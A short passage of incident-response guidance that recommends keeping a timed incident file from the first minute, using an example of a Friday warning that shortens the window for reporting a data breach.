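The person leading the response should therefore keep a short incident file from the first minute. It records who learned what and when, separates established facts from guesses, and lists each decision with its reason. The times are especially important because most of the reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If Keller reads a warning at 10:10 on Friday but the file begins on Monday morning, the company may believe it has three days left to report a data breach when it has only a few hours.
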